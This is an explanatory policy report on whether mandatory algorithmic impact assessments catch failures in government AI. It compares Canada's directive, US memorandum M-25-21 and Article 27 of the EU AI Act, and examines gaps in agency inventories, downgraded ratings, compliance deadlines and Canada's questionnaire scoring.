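# Do mandatory algorithmic impact assessments catch failures in government AI?

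## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and which governments require one

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of the harms that an automated or AI system could cause and the measures against them. The organization that plans to use the system completes the assessment before launch and updates it later. Canada has required its federal departments to do this since 2020. The United States requires similar "AI impact assessments" from federal agencies, and European Union law will require similar "fundamental rights impact assessments" from public bodies starting in December 2027.

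These systems help officials decide who gets a benefit, who gets a visa and whom to investigate for fraud. A flaw in such a system repeats in every case it affects, so governments want to find it early. It is hard to tell whether mandatory assessments find failures before people are harmed, because when an agency fixes or drops a faulty system before launch, courts and auditors have nothing to examine. Failures that assessments miss are easier to see because they may lead to a lawsuit or a public inquiry.

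### What an assessment contains and who completes it

Canada's assessment is the easiest to inspect because both the blank form and the finished results are public. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which writes and oversees the administrative rules that federal departments follow. The first risk questions cover why the department wants to automate, whether the program serves disadvantaged groups and whether the project needs new legal authority. Others cover the algorithm, including whether its outputs can be explained and how it uses protected characteristics, as well as the decision and the data. The largest set of risk questions, with 20, covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things, and how easily the department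 could reverse a bad decision. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, audit trails, privacy and how people can contest a result. The project's score places it at one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards the department must adopt.

Much of the Canadian questionnaire is descriptive. A department reports which measures it has against bias, but filling in the form does not test anything. The same rules require testing separately, so how informative the answers are depends on the work the department did beforehand.

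A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, is responsible for the assessment. The Secretariat recommends a team with mixed expertise, and the department must consult its lawyers at the concept stage, before it develops or buys anything. The team should complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when the results can still shape the project, and again just before launch, to confirm that the answers describe the system as built. The department publishes the second version on the government's open data portal. After launch, it must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

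Projects at level II or above also need a peer review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer first compares the department's answers with the supporting documents and confirms the impact level. If the answers don't match the documents, the review stops until the department deals with the discrepancy. One expert is enough at levels II and III, but level IV requires at least two independent reports. The department then publishes the full review or a plain-language summary before launch.

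The review is a real but limited check. The department chooses the reviewer, supplies the documents and decides which recommendations to accept. Reviewers should get access to the model where possible, but the guide does not expect them to reproduce its outputs. A conscientious reviewer can therefore expose an assessment answer that contradicts the documents, but will find it much harder to detect a flaw the documents never mention.

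*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current US rules for executive agencies. This memorandum, M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), specifies what an assessment must contain but lets each agency choose the form. An assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, backed by metrics or qualitative analysis, and must describe the data and explain why they suit the task. It must document possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how the agency plans to mitigate them. It must also include a reassessment schedule, a cost analysis, an independent reviewer's findings and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

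"Independent" in that list means only that the reviewer, who works inside the agency, had no part in developing the system. Any comments go into the file and to the official who signs, so that official cannot easily claim afterward to have been unaware of them. Agencies must also test the system before deployment. If a vendor withholds the code or the model, the agency has to query the system and observe its outputs, or give the vendor evaluation data and collect the results. Testing ought to give the reviewer some measurements of performance, which a questionnaire alone cannot provide.

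In the European Union, *Article 27* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires an organization deploying a high-risk system to produce an assessment (European Union, 2024). The assessment must describe how and how often the organization will use the system, which groups of people it will affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what the organization will do if those harms occur. The organization must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, of the results. Article 27 does not require an outside expert to check the assessment before the organization starts using the system.

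In all three designs, the agency that wants the system is the first to assess it. This has practical advantages, because the agency knows its program, controls the data and can change the design. But it may also be under pressure to proceed if it has a launch date, a signed contract and a minister who has already announced the project. Publication and review exist largely to offset that pressure, and the regimes differ most in how much of each they require.

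### From environmental reports to Canada's directive

The idea of an algorithmic impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before they undertook major projects. An agency could still build a damaging dam, but it first had to describe the damage and the alternatives in a document that the public and the courts could read.

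Privacy law also uses impact assessments. The US E-Government Act of 2002 required them for federal systems that handle personal information, and since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a "data protection impact assessment" before high-risk uses of personal data. Agencies and deployers can reuse this work in their AI assessments. Vought directs agencies to draw on their privacy assessments when they write the AI one, and a July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act lets deployers copy or refer to the relevant parts of a data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, but a privacy analysis may not help much in judging whether a model predicts well.

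In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research center in New York, proposed an impact assessment for algorithms in public agencies. Agencies would disclose their automated decision systems, assess them for fairness and bias, and give outside researchers access to them. The public could comment on the assessments and challenge any they thought inadequate.

Canada was drafting a rule at the same time. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a short history of the policy, lists a first draft from 2018. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2019) took effect on April 1, 2019, and departments had until April 1, 2020 to comply. It includes several of AI Now's elements, among them self-assessment, publication and expert review. Others are weaker or missing. The department commissions the experts itself,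 and the directive provides no public comment period before launch, although the questionnaire asks whom the department consulted. A revision in April 2023 gave departments another year to bring existing systems into line with its requirements on bias testing, data governance, peer review and explanations to the people affected.

### Where the duty applies in late 2026

The table compares the Canadian, American and EU rules.

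| Regime | Trigger | Publication | Outside review | Penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision, if developed or bought after April 1, 2020 | Final results, before launch | One expert at levels II and III, two at level IV; the department chooses them | Discretionary measures under financial administration law (2023 text) | April 1, 2019, with compliance by April 1, 2020 |
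| United States: memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact AI | No duty to publish the assessment; public summaries of waivers | None; a reviewer inside the agency | No fine; the agency must stop using non-compliant AI | Issued April 3, 2025, with a 365-day deadline |
| European Union: AI Act, Article 27 | Most listed high-risk uses by public bodies and private providers of public services | Results go to the national regulator; a summary goes into an EU database | None required before use | Each member state sets its own | December 2, 2027 |

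Canada's requirement applies to any system that replaces or assists human judgment in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The system does not have to use machine learning; a set of handwritten rules can qualify, and so can a tool that only summarizes a file for the officer who decides. A pilot counts if its outputs affect real clients. The requirement does not cover software that applies a clear legal threshold, such as a minimum age, because no judgment is involved. It also does not cover pure research.

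The directive covers only about 97 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays some benefits, is not among them because its own statute excludes it. National security systems are also exempt, although the Secretariat urges departments to comply as far as they can. A system from before April 2020 stays exempt until the department significantly modifies it. Using the system on a new group of people counts as such a modification, and so does retraining a model if that significantly changes how the system works. Departments can also ask a central review board for an exception.

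By contrast, the American requirement covers a broad range of institutions but a narrower range of technology. Vought extended the memorandum to independent regulatory agencies, but it requires an assessment only for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so an agency could discriminate through a badly designed points table without having to do an assessment under M-25-21. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including decisions on eligibility for benefits, the detection of fraud against government services, and risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking to enter the country.

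Agencies can avoid the duty in several ways. An official can determine in writing that a listed use does not meet the definition. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of either decision, with reasons, to the extent the law allows. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it, which is nearly the reverse of the Canadian rule. The duty does not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems.

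The memorandum replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, issued in March 2024, but kept the assessment requirement in a revised form. Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. Those practices include the assessment, testing, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for the uses that Article 27 covers. The EU attributed the change to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Public authorities with high-risk systems already in service before the new date have until August 2, 2030 to comply, as long as the systems' design doesn't change. As of December 2026, no public body in the EU has to complete an assessment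 under Article 27, so any evidence on whether mandatory assessments work has to come from other rules.

Penalties for governments that break their own rules are mild in all three places. Under the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, non-compliance can lead to any measure that financial administration law permits and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, considers appropriate. A later draft, in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), omits that section. EU member states will set their own penalties, which may include fines or warnings. In the United States, an agency must discontinue a high-impact use that does not meet the minimum practices. This looks like the toughest rule on paper, but the agency itself decides whether its use complies, and OMB sees the records through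 periodic reviews or on request.

The United Kingdom has three overlapping duties that together cover much of the same ground as an AIA, though none is a full AIA. Data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk uses of personal data. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their policies affect protected groups, but doesn't prescribe a written form. Since 2024, central departments have also had to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that on February 5, 2026, a more permissive system built on safeguards replaced the general ban on fully automated decisions with significant effects. This change makes any checks an agency carries out in advance more important.

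The Netherlands has the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021. It is a guided discussion among the people responsible for an algorithm. In 2022 the Dutch parliament asked the government, by motion, to make it compulsory, but a motion does not bind an agency as a statute would. Ontario's directive on responsible use of AI, in effect since December 1, 2024, requires provincial ministries and agencies to assess and manage the risks of the AI they use. Australia's federal AI policy began in September 2024 without a compulsory impact assessment, and a second version added one in December 2025 for uses that meet certain criteria.

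### Four steps between a flaw and a catch

In this report, a failure is an unlawful, discriminatory or materially wrong pattern of outputs or decisions that a court, auditor, inquiry, regulator or published test has established. One mistaken letter is not a failure, but a tendency to send mistaken letters to one group is. An assessment catches a failure if it identifies the problem and the agency stops or corrects the system before the harm becomes widespread.

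In an invented example, a national agency pays housing benefit to 400,000 households. It buys a model that ranks them by predicted likelihood of overpayment, a practice known as risk scoring. Each year its staff investigate the top 10,000, and payments stop during an investigation. The model learned from old case files, when investigators concentrated on people with irregular working hours, so it places those people near the top far more often than their actual error rate justifies. Thousands of them will go without rent money for weeks because the model overestimated their risk.

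For an assessment to catch this, four things have to go right, and together they form a detection chain.

The system has to be in scope. The American memorandum probably covers it, since fraud detection is on the list of presumed uses, but would not cover a simple scoring sheet with the same bias. Canada's directive would cover both, unless the agency had bought the tool in 2019 and made few changes to it since. Someone in the agency also has to recognize that the rule applies, and a manager who thinks of the model as a routine administrative tool may never check.

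Next, the agency has to complete the assessment before the first payments stop. An assessment in the second year could still lead to a correction, but by then the agency would have suspended payments to up to 20,000 households. Even an assessment finished the week before launch may be too late in practice if the agency has already signed the contract and ended the old process.

The answers also have to be accurate, and even an honest answer can leave a flaw hidden. Suppose the form includes a question about measures against bias, and the project team reports that the vendor tested the model. The vendor tested for bias by sex and age but not by working hours, because nobody thought of them as a category. To find the flaw, the team would have to compare the model's rankings with the real error rates of different groups, or a reviewer would have to ask why the training data came from investigations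 that were never random.

Last, someone has to act on the findings. If the reviewer spots the problem and records it, the official in charge can delay the launch and have the vendor retrain the model on a random sample of cases, or can note the concern, promise to monitor it and sign off. If the official signs off, the households still lose their payments, so the failure does not count as caught even though the assessment identified it.

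If any one of these steps breaks down, the failure gets through, and good work at later steps cannot make up for it. Even a careful reviewer cannot catch problems in a system that nobody submitted for review. The steps also need different remedies. Wider legal definitions can bring more systems under review, but they do not stop an official from ignoring a warning.

The definition of a catch is strict. If claimants' appeals reveal the bias after six months, the assessment gets no credit, because the appeals process found it. Nor does it count as a catch if the agency cancels the project over its cost, even if that spares many people. The definition also leaves out a benefit that defenders of AIAs could fairly point to. Engineers who know they will have to answer questions about training data may choose better data from the start, which prevents the failure. The detection rate, which is the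 share of failing systems whose failure the assessment caught, does not count failures prevented this way.

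## Whether the systems that need an assessment get one

Many systems that need an assessment do not get one. The best evidence comes from the United States, where each federal agency must publish a use case inventory, an annual list of its AI uses that shows which ones it rates as high-impact. Auditors and reporters have compared these inventories with contracts, earlier inventories and what officials told them. They have found systems that were missing, systems that agencies moved out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and systems that had been in use for a year before the agency listed them as in use.

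The US federal inventory of AI uses for 2025 has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, about half of them in use or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies rated 445 of the entries, or 12.3%, as high-impact, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). OMB's memorandum requires an assessment before deployment for those 445 uses, so whether the right systems get assessed depends on whether agencies rated them correctly.

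The total is also somewhat uncertain. Global Government Forum calculated that it grew 105% in a year, while Brookings calculated 69%, because they started from different figures for 2024. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 and attributed the increase to broader reporting of research projects rather than a real change in its use of AI, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the trade news site FedScoop.

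### Systems missing from the list

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses on its internal list in June 2025. It could withhold 65 of them from the public version because they were sensitive or exempt research. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, checked the internal list and found that some AI was missing from it (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

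One tool missing from the IRS's list came from ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, partly through biometrics. IRS officials told GAO they had not known the company used AI. The list also omitted several contracted tools that the agency's criminal investigators had for gathering online information to build cases. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew the IRS had a review process for AI but did not realize it applied to AI supplied by contractors. The investigators also said that listing their tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement, but they planned to add seven uses.

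Many of the systems on the list were added late. The IRS had started 43 of them before it published its first inventory in August 2022, but did not list them internally until 2023 or later. Another 27 took several months to appear, and 11 took a year or more. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but it did not list the tool until June 2025. Some of this delay was probably harmless, since about three-fifths of the listed uses were still in development.

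A system can also go unassessed when it shares an entry with another one. The IRS built a model to select tax returns for audit in a research program. Two other units then used it to choose returns for audits aimed at noncompliance, and the agency kept all three uses under a single entry. IRS officials defended this by saying the goal was similar. GAO disagreed, because each use affects a different group of taxpayers and might need its own high-impact rating. Under Canada's rules, extending a system to new clients in this way would require a new assessment.

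GAO audited the list, not the assessments, and found its examples by reading documents and interviewing officials. As of May 2025, nobody had searched the agency's existing contracts for AI, and thousands of contracting documents remained unexamined. The known omissions are therefore a minimum, and they can't be used to calculate what percentage of systems the list leaves out.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports loans to small firms, did not publish an inventory of its AI uses until March 12, 2026, although a 2020 executive order required one. The agency adopted a machine learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programs. Officials told GAO that they believed they had nothing to report for 2021 through 2023 because they had not asked any office other than the chief information officer's. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and promised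 on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* reports that by the time auditors asked why, the staff responsible had left and nobody could find a record of the decision.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had the same problem on a larger scale. In February 2025, its inspector general noted that DHS had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including facial recognition at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). For comparison, the department's full 2025 inventory had 238 entries.

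### Systems that supposedly do not decide anything

An agency still doesn't have to assess a listed system if it concludes that the system plays too small a part in decisions. Canada's directive leaves little room for that argument because it also covers systems that only support a decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's examples include sorting applications by complexity, estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and showing an officer information drawn from several sources. The directive doesn't cover a program that checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, or a chatbot that directs people to government websites.

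Even so, departments and their critics can disagree about whether a tool needs an assessment. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada built Chinook in 2018 to speed up the processing of visa applications. It takes data from the department's case system, lays out many applications in a spreadsheet and helps officers write refusals. The department maintains that Chinook doesn't need an AIA because it uses no AI and makes no decisions. Immigration lawyers reply that how a tool presents a file and how fast it lets an officer work can influence who gets refused.

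Under the Secretariat's current guidance, the lawyers have the better argument about what Chinook does, because the directive covers software without AI and the presentation of information to an officer. The department's better defense is Chinook's age, which is unrelated to whether the tool is fair. Chinook is older than the April 2020 cutoff, so the directive applies only if the department has significantly modified it since then.

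The American test is narrower, and agencies have relied heavily on its requirement that the AI's output be a principal basis for a decision. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated only two of the nearly 450 uses it listed for 2025 as high-impact, and neither was in use yet, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* In 2024, the department had flagged four uses for extra safeguards under the Biden administration's similar categories, but none of the four was rated high-impact in 2025.

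One of them is a Palantir software system used by the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied migrant children. Border officials send the office free-text notices about children separated from their parents, and the system extracts the details. HHS reasoned that a tool "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true of each decision taken separately, but if the software misreads a notice, an official could work from a wrong account of why a child was separated. Under the department's reading, nobody has to test how often the software makes such errors.

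Another of the four tools sorted reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care. In 2024 HHS wrote that the AI would recommend which reports to handle first. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under a new title, but it doesn't mention priorities. The lower rating is reasonable if the office removed that function, but if it only rewrote the description, the entry now omits the riskiest part of the tool. The published entries don't show which happened.

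In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, extended this reasoning to hiring across federal agencies. Employment decisions are on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM advised agencies that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analyzing hiring metrics generally falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OPM argues that if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that agencies had been too cautious.

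This argument has some merit, because an official who really does reconsider each application is not relying on the software in the way OMB had in mind. But it is hard to know whether that review takes place. An agency that treats a tool as low impact can skip the testing and monitoring that might show that its reviewers almost never depart from the tool's output. Reviewers also need time. Will (2026) reported in October that an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

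Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. He told FedScoop that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably have a large influence on who gets the job. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat lists AI résumé screening as a covered use, so a Canadian federal agency would need an AIA for the same product, while a U.S. federal agency would usually need no assessment.

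Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, has suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to determine. Her test, which is close to Canada's, would cover a lot of harmless software along with the risky tools. Canada handles this by assigning impact levels after a system enters the assessment process. The American approach requires the hardest judgment before anyone has gathered evidence about the system.

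### Lower ratings and long pilots

Brookings matched entries in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact rating and 32 (about 15%) lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and one was machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses moved up into the high-impact category.

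Most of the flagged uses that Brookings could trace stayed flagged through a change of administration, which is somewhat reassuring. But the 15% applies only to those 207 uses. Agencies had flagged 351 in 2024, and Brookings could not follow the other 144 or so because the names had changed, the agency had dropped them or the entries had no consistent identifier.

A separate label covers uses that an agency first presumes are high-impact and then decides are not. The 2025 inventory had 110 of these, about one for every four uses that agencies accepted as high-impact. Some of these decisions are surely correct. An agency should be able to explain why a search tool presumed to be high-impact isn't dangerous, and the memorandum calls for it to publish a summary of its reasons.

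DHS did not always explain how it classified its AI systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the inventory DHS updated in July 2026 with the January version. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without a justification and had erased the risk management information it had previously entered. For a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, the department did give a reason that readers can dispute. It described the database as an advanced search function and not the principal basis for any decision.

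In the same update, DHS also moved the Transportation Security Administration's "Answer Engine," a screening tool, into the high-impact category and provided information on its safeguards. But the tool went live on June 11, and the department marked the required appeal process as not applicable. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or kept from traveling.

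Agencies can also avoid an assessment by running a system as a pilot, because OMB exempts small, short pilots. The department reported that ICE's license plate tool had been operational since September 2025. In July, ICE changed the tool's status back to a pilot without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard entries, which had all been marked "in-progress." The exemption may be legitimate if ICE has reduced the tool to a small trial, but not if officers are using it as before.

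Labels can stay wrong for a long time even when nobody seems to benefit. The January inventory listed the Coast Guard's high-impact tool for detecting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operating since September 2024. The same inventory listed an ICE translation service for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. The July version gives the service's start date as June 2025, so the public list was about a year behind.

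The SBA's fraud pilot combines several of these problems. The agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for software to detect fraud in pandemic loans. It did not list the pilot in its inventory, and its managers told the inspector general that the use was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the inspector general disagreed. SBA (2026) had already announced on July 14 that it was formalizing the project and deploying the software to identify and investigate fraud.

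The inventory covered 2025 and the contract came a month later, which may explain why the pilot was missing but doesn't explain the rating. OMB presumes that detecting fraud against government services is high-impact, and the inspector general also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

### The deadline of April 3, 2026

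Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum practices, including the assessment, in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the positions of 15 of them by name, which the table summarizes.

| Agency | High-impact uses | Position in April 2026 |
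|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Reported compliance and filled in all nine compliance fields; moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| Labor | 1 | Reported compliance; paused or ended uses that fell short |
| NASA | 1 | Reported compliance, but its inventory shows unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Met some requirements; no information on appeals for either use |
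| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 1 deployed | Had not met all the requirements; reclassified a records system as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 deployed, both reclassified | No longer had to comply for either use |
| General Services Administration | Not stated | Had terminated nothing; its inventory has no risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | None identified | No high-impact uses, by their own account |
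| Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice, DHS | No updated figures | No updated inventory and no reply to FedScoop |

Only Veterans Affairs and Labor reported full compliance without an obvious gap in their inventories, and Labor had a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. Veterans Affairs matters much more, because its 90 deployed uses include AI that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. Of its whole inventory, 59% was rated high-impact, including many uses at earlier stages that did not yet have to meet any requirements by the deadline.

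A completed field shows only that someone entered an answer, not how good the assessment was. Friedler noted that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published more detail about its safeguards in 2024 than in its 2025 inventory. Still, the department had more high-impact uses than any other agency and accounted for all of those in use, which makes it harder for agencies with one or two to argue that the task was impossible.

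The uses that Energy and the EPA reclassified quite possibly should never have been rated high-impact. Energy's two were Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a general office assistant and a kit for building such assistants. The EPA's was a records management system. But both agencies changed the ratings in the month of the deadline, which removed the duty without anyone completing the work it required.

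The agencies with no update matter more because they hold so much of the risky AI. High-impact uses made up 36% of the Justice Department's inventory and 23% of DHS's, which works out to roughly 170 uses, more than a third of the 445 high-impact uses across the government. DHS was using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets officers photograph a person and check the face against a database.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop reviewed about 20 agency compliance plans in the fall of 2025 and found none that disclosed a waiver (*Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, 2025). By the following April, it had found one in use, at the Energy Department. The department's chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have found the requirements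 manageable. Another possible explanation is that they gain little from a waiver, which they must report to OMB and reconsider every year, if they can simply decide that a use is not high-impact.

The best government-wide figure on completion comes from Brookings, which found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information on risk. That count would include a use that had an impact assessment but no appeal process, so the share with no assessment may be smaller. Most of the data predate the April deadline, as agencies began publishing their inventories in January. The figure therefore shows how much agencies had left to do in the last few months, but doesn't give a completion rate for April.

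Later information has come one agency at a time. In its July update, DHS generally filled in the risk management entries for its more than 50 high-impact uses. It may have had the safeguards in place by April and only published them late. Otherwise, the memorandum required it to stop using those systems until the safeguards were in place. In comments to FedScoop, Anex-Ries asked what had happened between April and July, and DHS did not respond before publication. DHS retired four uses between January and July, including ICE's "Hurricane Score," which had been used since 2019 to rate how likely a noncitizen was to abscond.

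The July update did not satisfy the department's critics. In October, *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

### Counts from other countries

Audit offices elsewhere have checked whether anyone assessed the systems in use, which is more direct evidence than the American inventories provide. The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organizations in 2024, and they reported 433 AI systems at various stages. The Australian National Audit Office published an audit of the country's tax office in 2025. Canada and the United Kingdom publish records that allow outsiders to make only a rough comparison.

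| Country | What the figure covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 inventory | Deployed high-impact uses | More than 85% lacked some required risk information |
| Netherlands, 2024 | AI systems in use at the surveyed organizations | More than half had no risk assessment |
| Australia, 2024 | 43 AI models in use at the tax office | About three-quarters had no completed data ethics assessment |
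| Canada, late 2025 | More than 400 systems in the first federal AI register | A few dozen published AIAs |
| United Kingdom, January 2025 | Unknown number of algorithmic tools | 33 published transparency records |

The Dutch and Australian figures are the most comparable because both show how many systems in use had an assessment, although the assessments differ and the Australian figure covers only one agency. Both include systems of every risk level, so they are not directly comparable with the American percentage, which covers only high-impact uses and counts those missing any item. Dutch agencies had no general duty to complete an algorithm assessment, and the Australian assessment was the tax office's own internal requirement. Under these fairly weak obligations, a large share of systems in both places went into use without the assessment.

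The Canadian figures do not give a completion rate, because the register includes AI that never touches an administrative decision and the directive exempts older systems and some institutions. To calculate a rate, someone would have to decide which entries in the register the directive covers. OECD's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an entry in the organization's policy database, reports that the government built the register from AIAs, access to information requests, answers to questions in Parliament and other existing records. AIAs alone would have given a very incomplete picture of federal AI, as one would expect when the directive covers only administrative decisions.

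Nobody has published a full count of the British tools that ought to have a transparency record, so the share that have one is unknown. A transparency record also isn't an impact assessment, since it only describes a tool to the public. The 33 records show little beyond slow publication in the first year of the duty.

### Why agencies fell behind

American agencies have mostly blamed staffing, government shutdowns and unclear definitions. OMB's memorandum gave them a year, but most of its practices carried over from the Biden administration's March 2024 version, so agencies had about two years to prepare.

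GAO found that the IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 because too few people remained to do them. The agency's research group had lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full- or part-time. Across the government, Brookings counted 318 advertised technical jobs that mentioned AI in 2024, and only about 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to the following spring.

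But agencies with too few people to assess AI kept launching it. ICE nearly doubled its number of listed uses between 2024 and 2025. In January 2026, three months before the deadline, it introduced an AI tool for screening résumés, which it had retired by July. Contractors may be part of the reason, since they were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which the inventory gives that information. A vendor can supply most of the labor for a launch, but the agency's own staff have to assess the result. This helps explain the backlog, but under the memorandum, a shortage of reviewers is not a reason to keep an unassessed system running.

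Shutdowns explain less. The one in the fall of 2025 lasted 43 days, and because of it the administration moved the inventory deadline from December 2 to January 28, but it did not move the April deadline. DHS then went through a second, partial shutdown that had lasted more than 50 days when FedScoop wrote about the deadline. Together the two shutdowns took up roughly three months, which would have hurt a department that left the work until the final year. They are an even weaker excuse for missing compliance plans. NASA and the Justice Department both mentioned the shutdown when FedScoop asked about their missing documents, but agencies had to publish the plans by September 30, 2025, the day before it began.

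The complaint about definitions has the most support. OMB told agencies to include every regression model, however simple, in their 2023 inventories, then dropped that instruction in 2024. The IRS investigators said the 2024 rules were unclear about commercial tools. The examples of high-risk AI also changed. FedScoop reported that they still included medical devices and biometric identification, but no longer included election integrity or copying a person's voice without consent.

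The ratings suggest that agencies understand "high-impact" very differently. Health and medical uses made up 45% of Veterans Affairs' inventory and 20% of HHS's, yet Veterans Affairs rated 59% of its uses as high-impact and HHS rated fewer than 1%. The difference in their work can explain some of that gap but hardly all of it. More time would not have closed the gap, because neither department was still classifying its uses. OMB would have to say which of them had read the definition correctly.

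## How Canada's questionnaire turns answers into a risk level

In Canada, a department answers multiple-choice questions about its system, and software adds up the points and assigns one of four impact levels. This leaves less room for disagreement over the rating than letting departments choose it themselves, because two departments that give the same answers get the same level. But near the boundary between levels, a single point can determine whether a person has to make the final decision.

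### Where the points come from

In the version current in 2026, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a project can collect up to 169 points for risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |
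| Total | 65 | 169 | |

Officials at the Secretariat set these weights by judging how much each question matters compared with the others, according to Kaye's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, published in 2024 by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. For example, using personal data adds points. A score of 53% is therefore a sum of expert judgments about importance, not a 53% chance of harm.

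The technology itself adds little to the risk score. A vendor's model that is secret, hard to explain and still changing could score all 32 algorithm and system points, but those alone come to 19%, which is Level I. This suits a directive about decisions, since a crude scoring sheet can hurt people as badly as a neural network. The worst possible answers to every impact and data question add up to 107 points, or 63%, which is only Level III. Such a project would need at least 22 more points from the other areas to reach Level IV.

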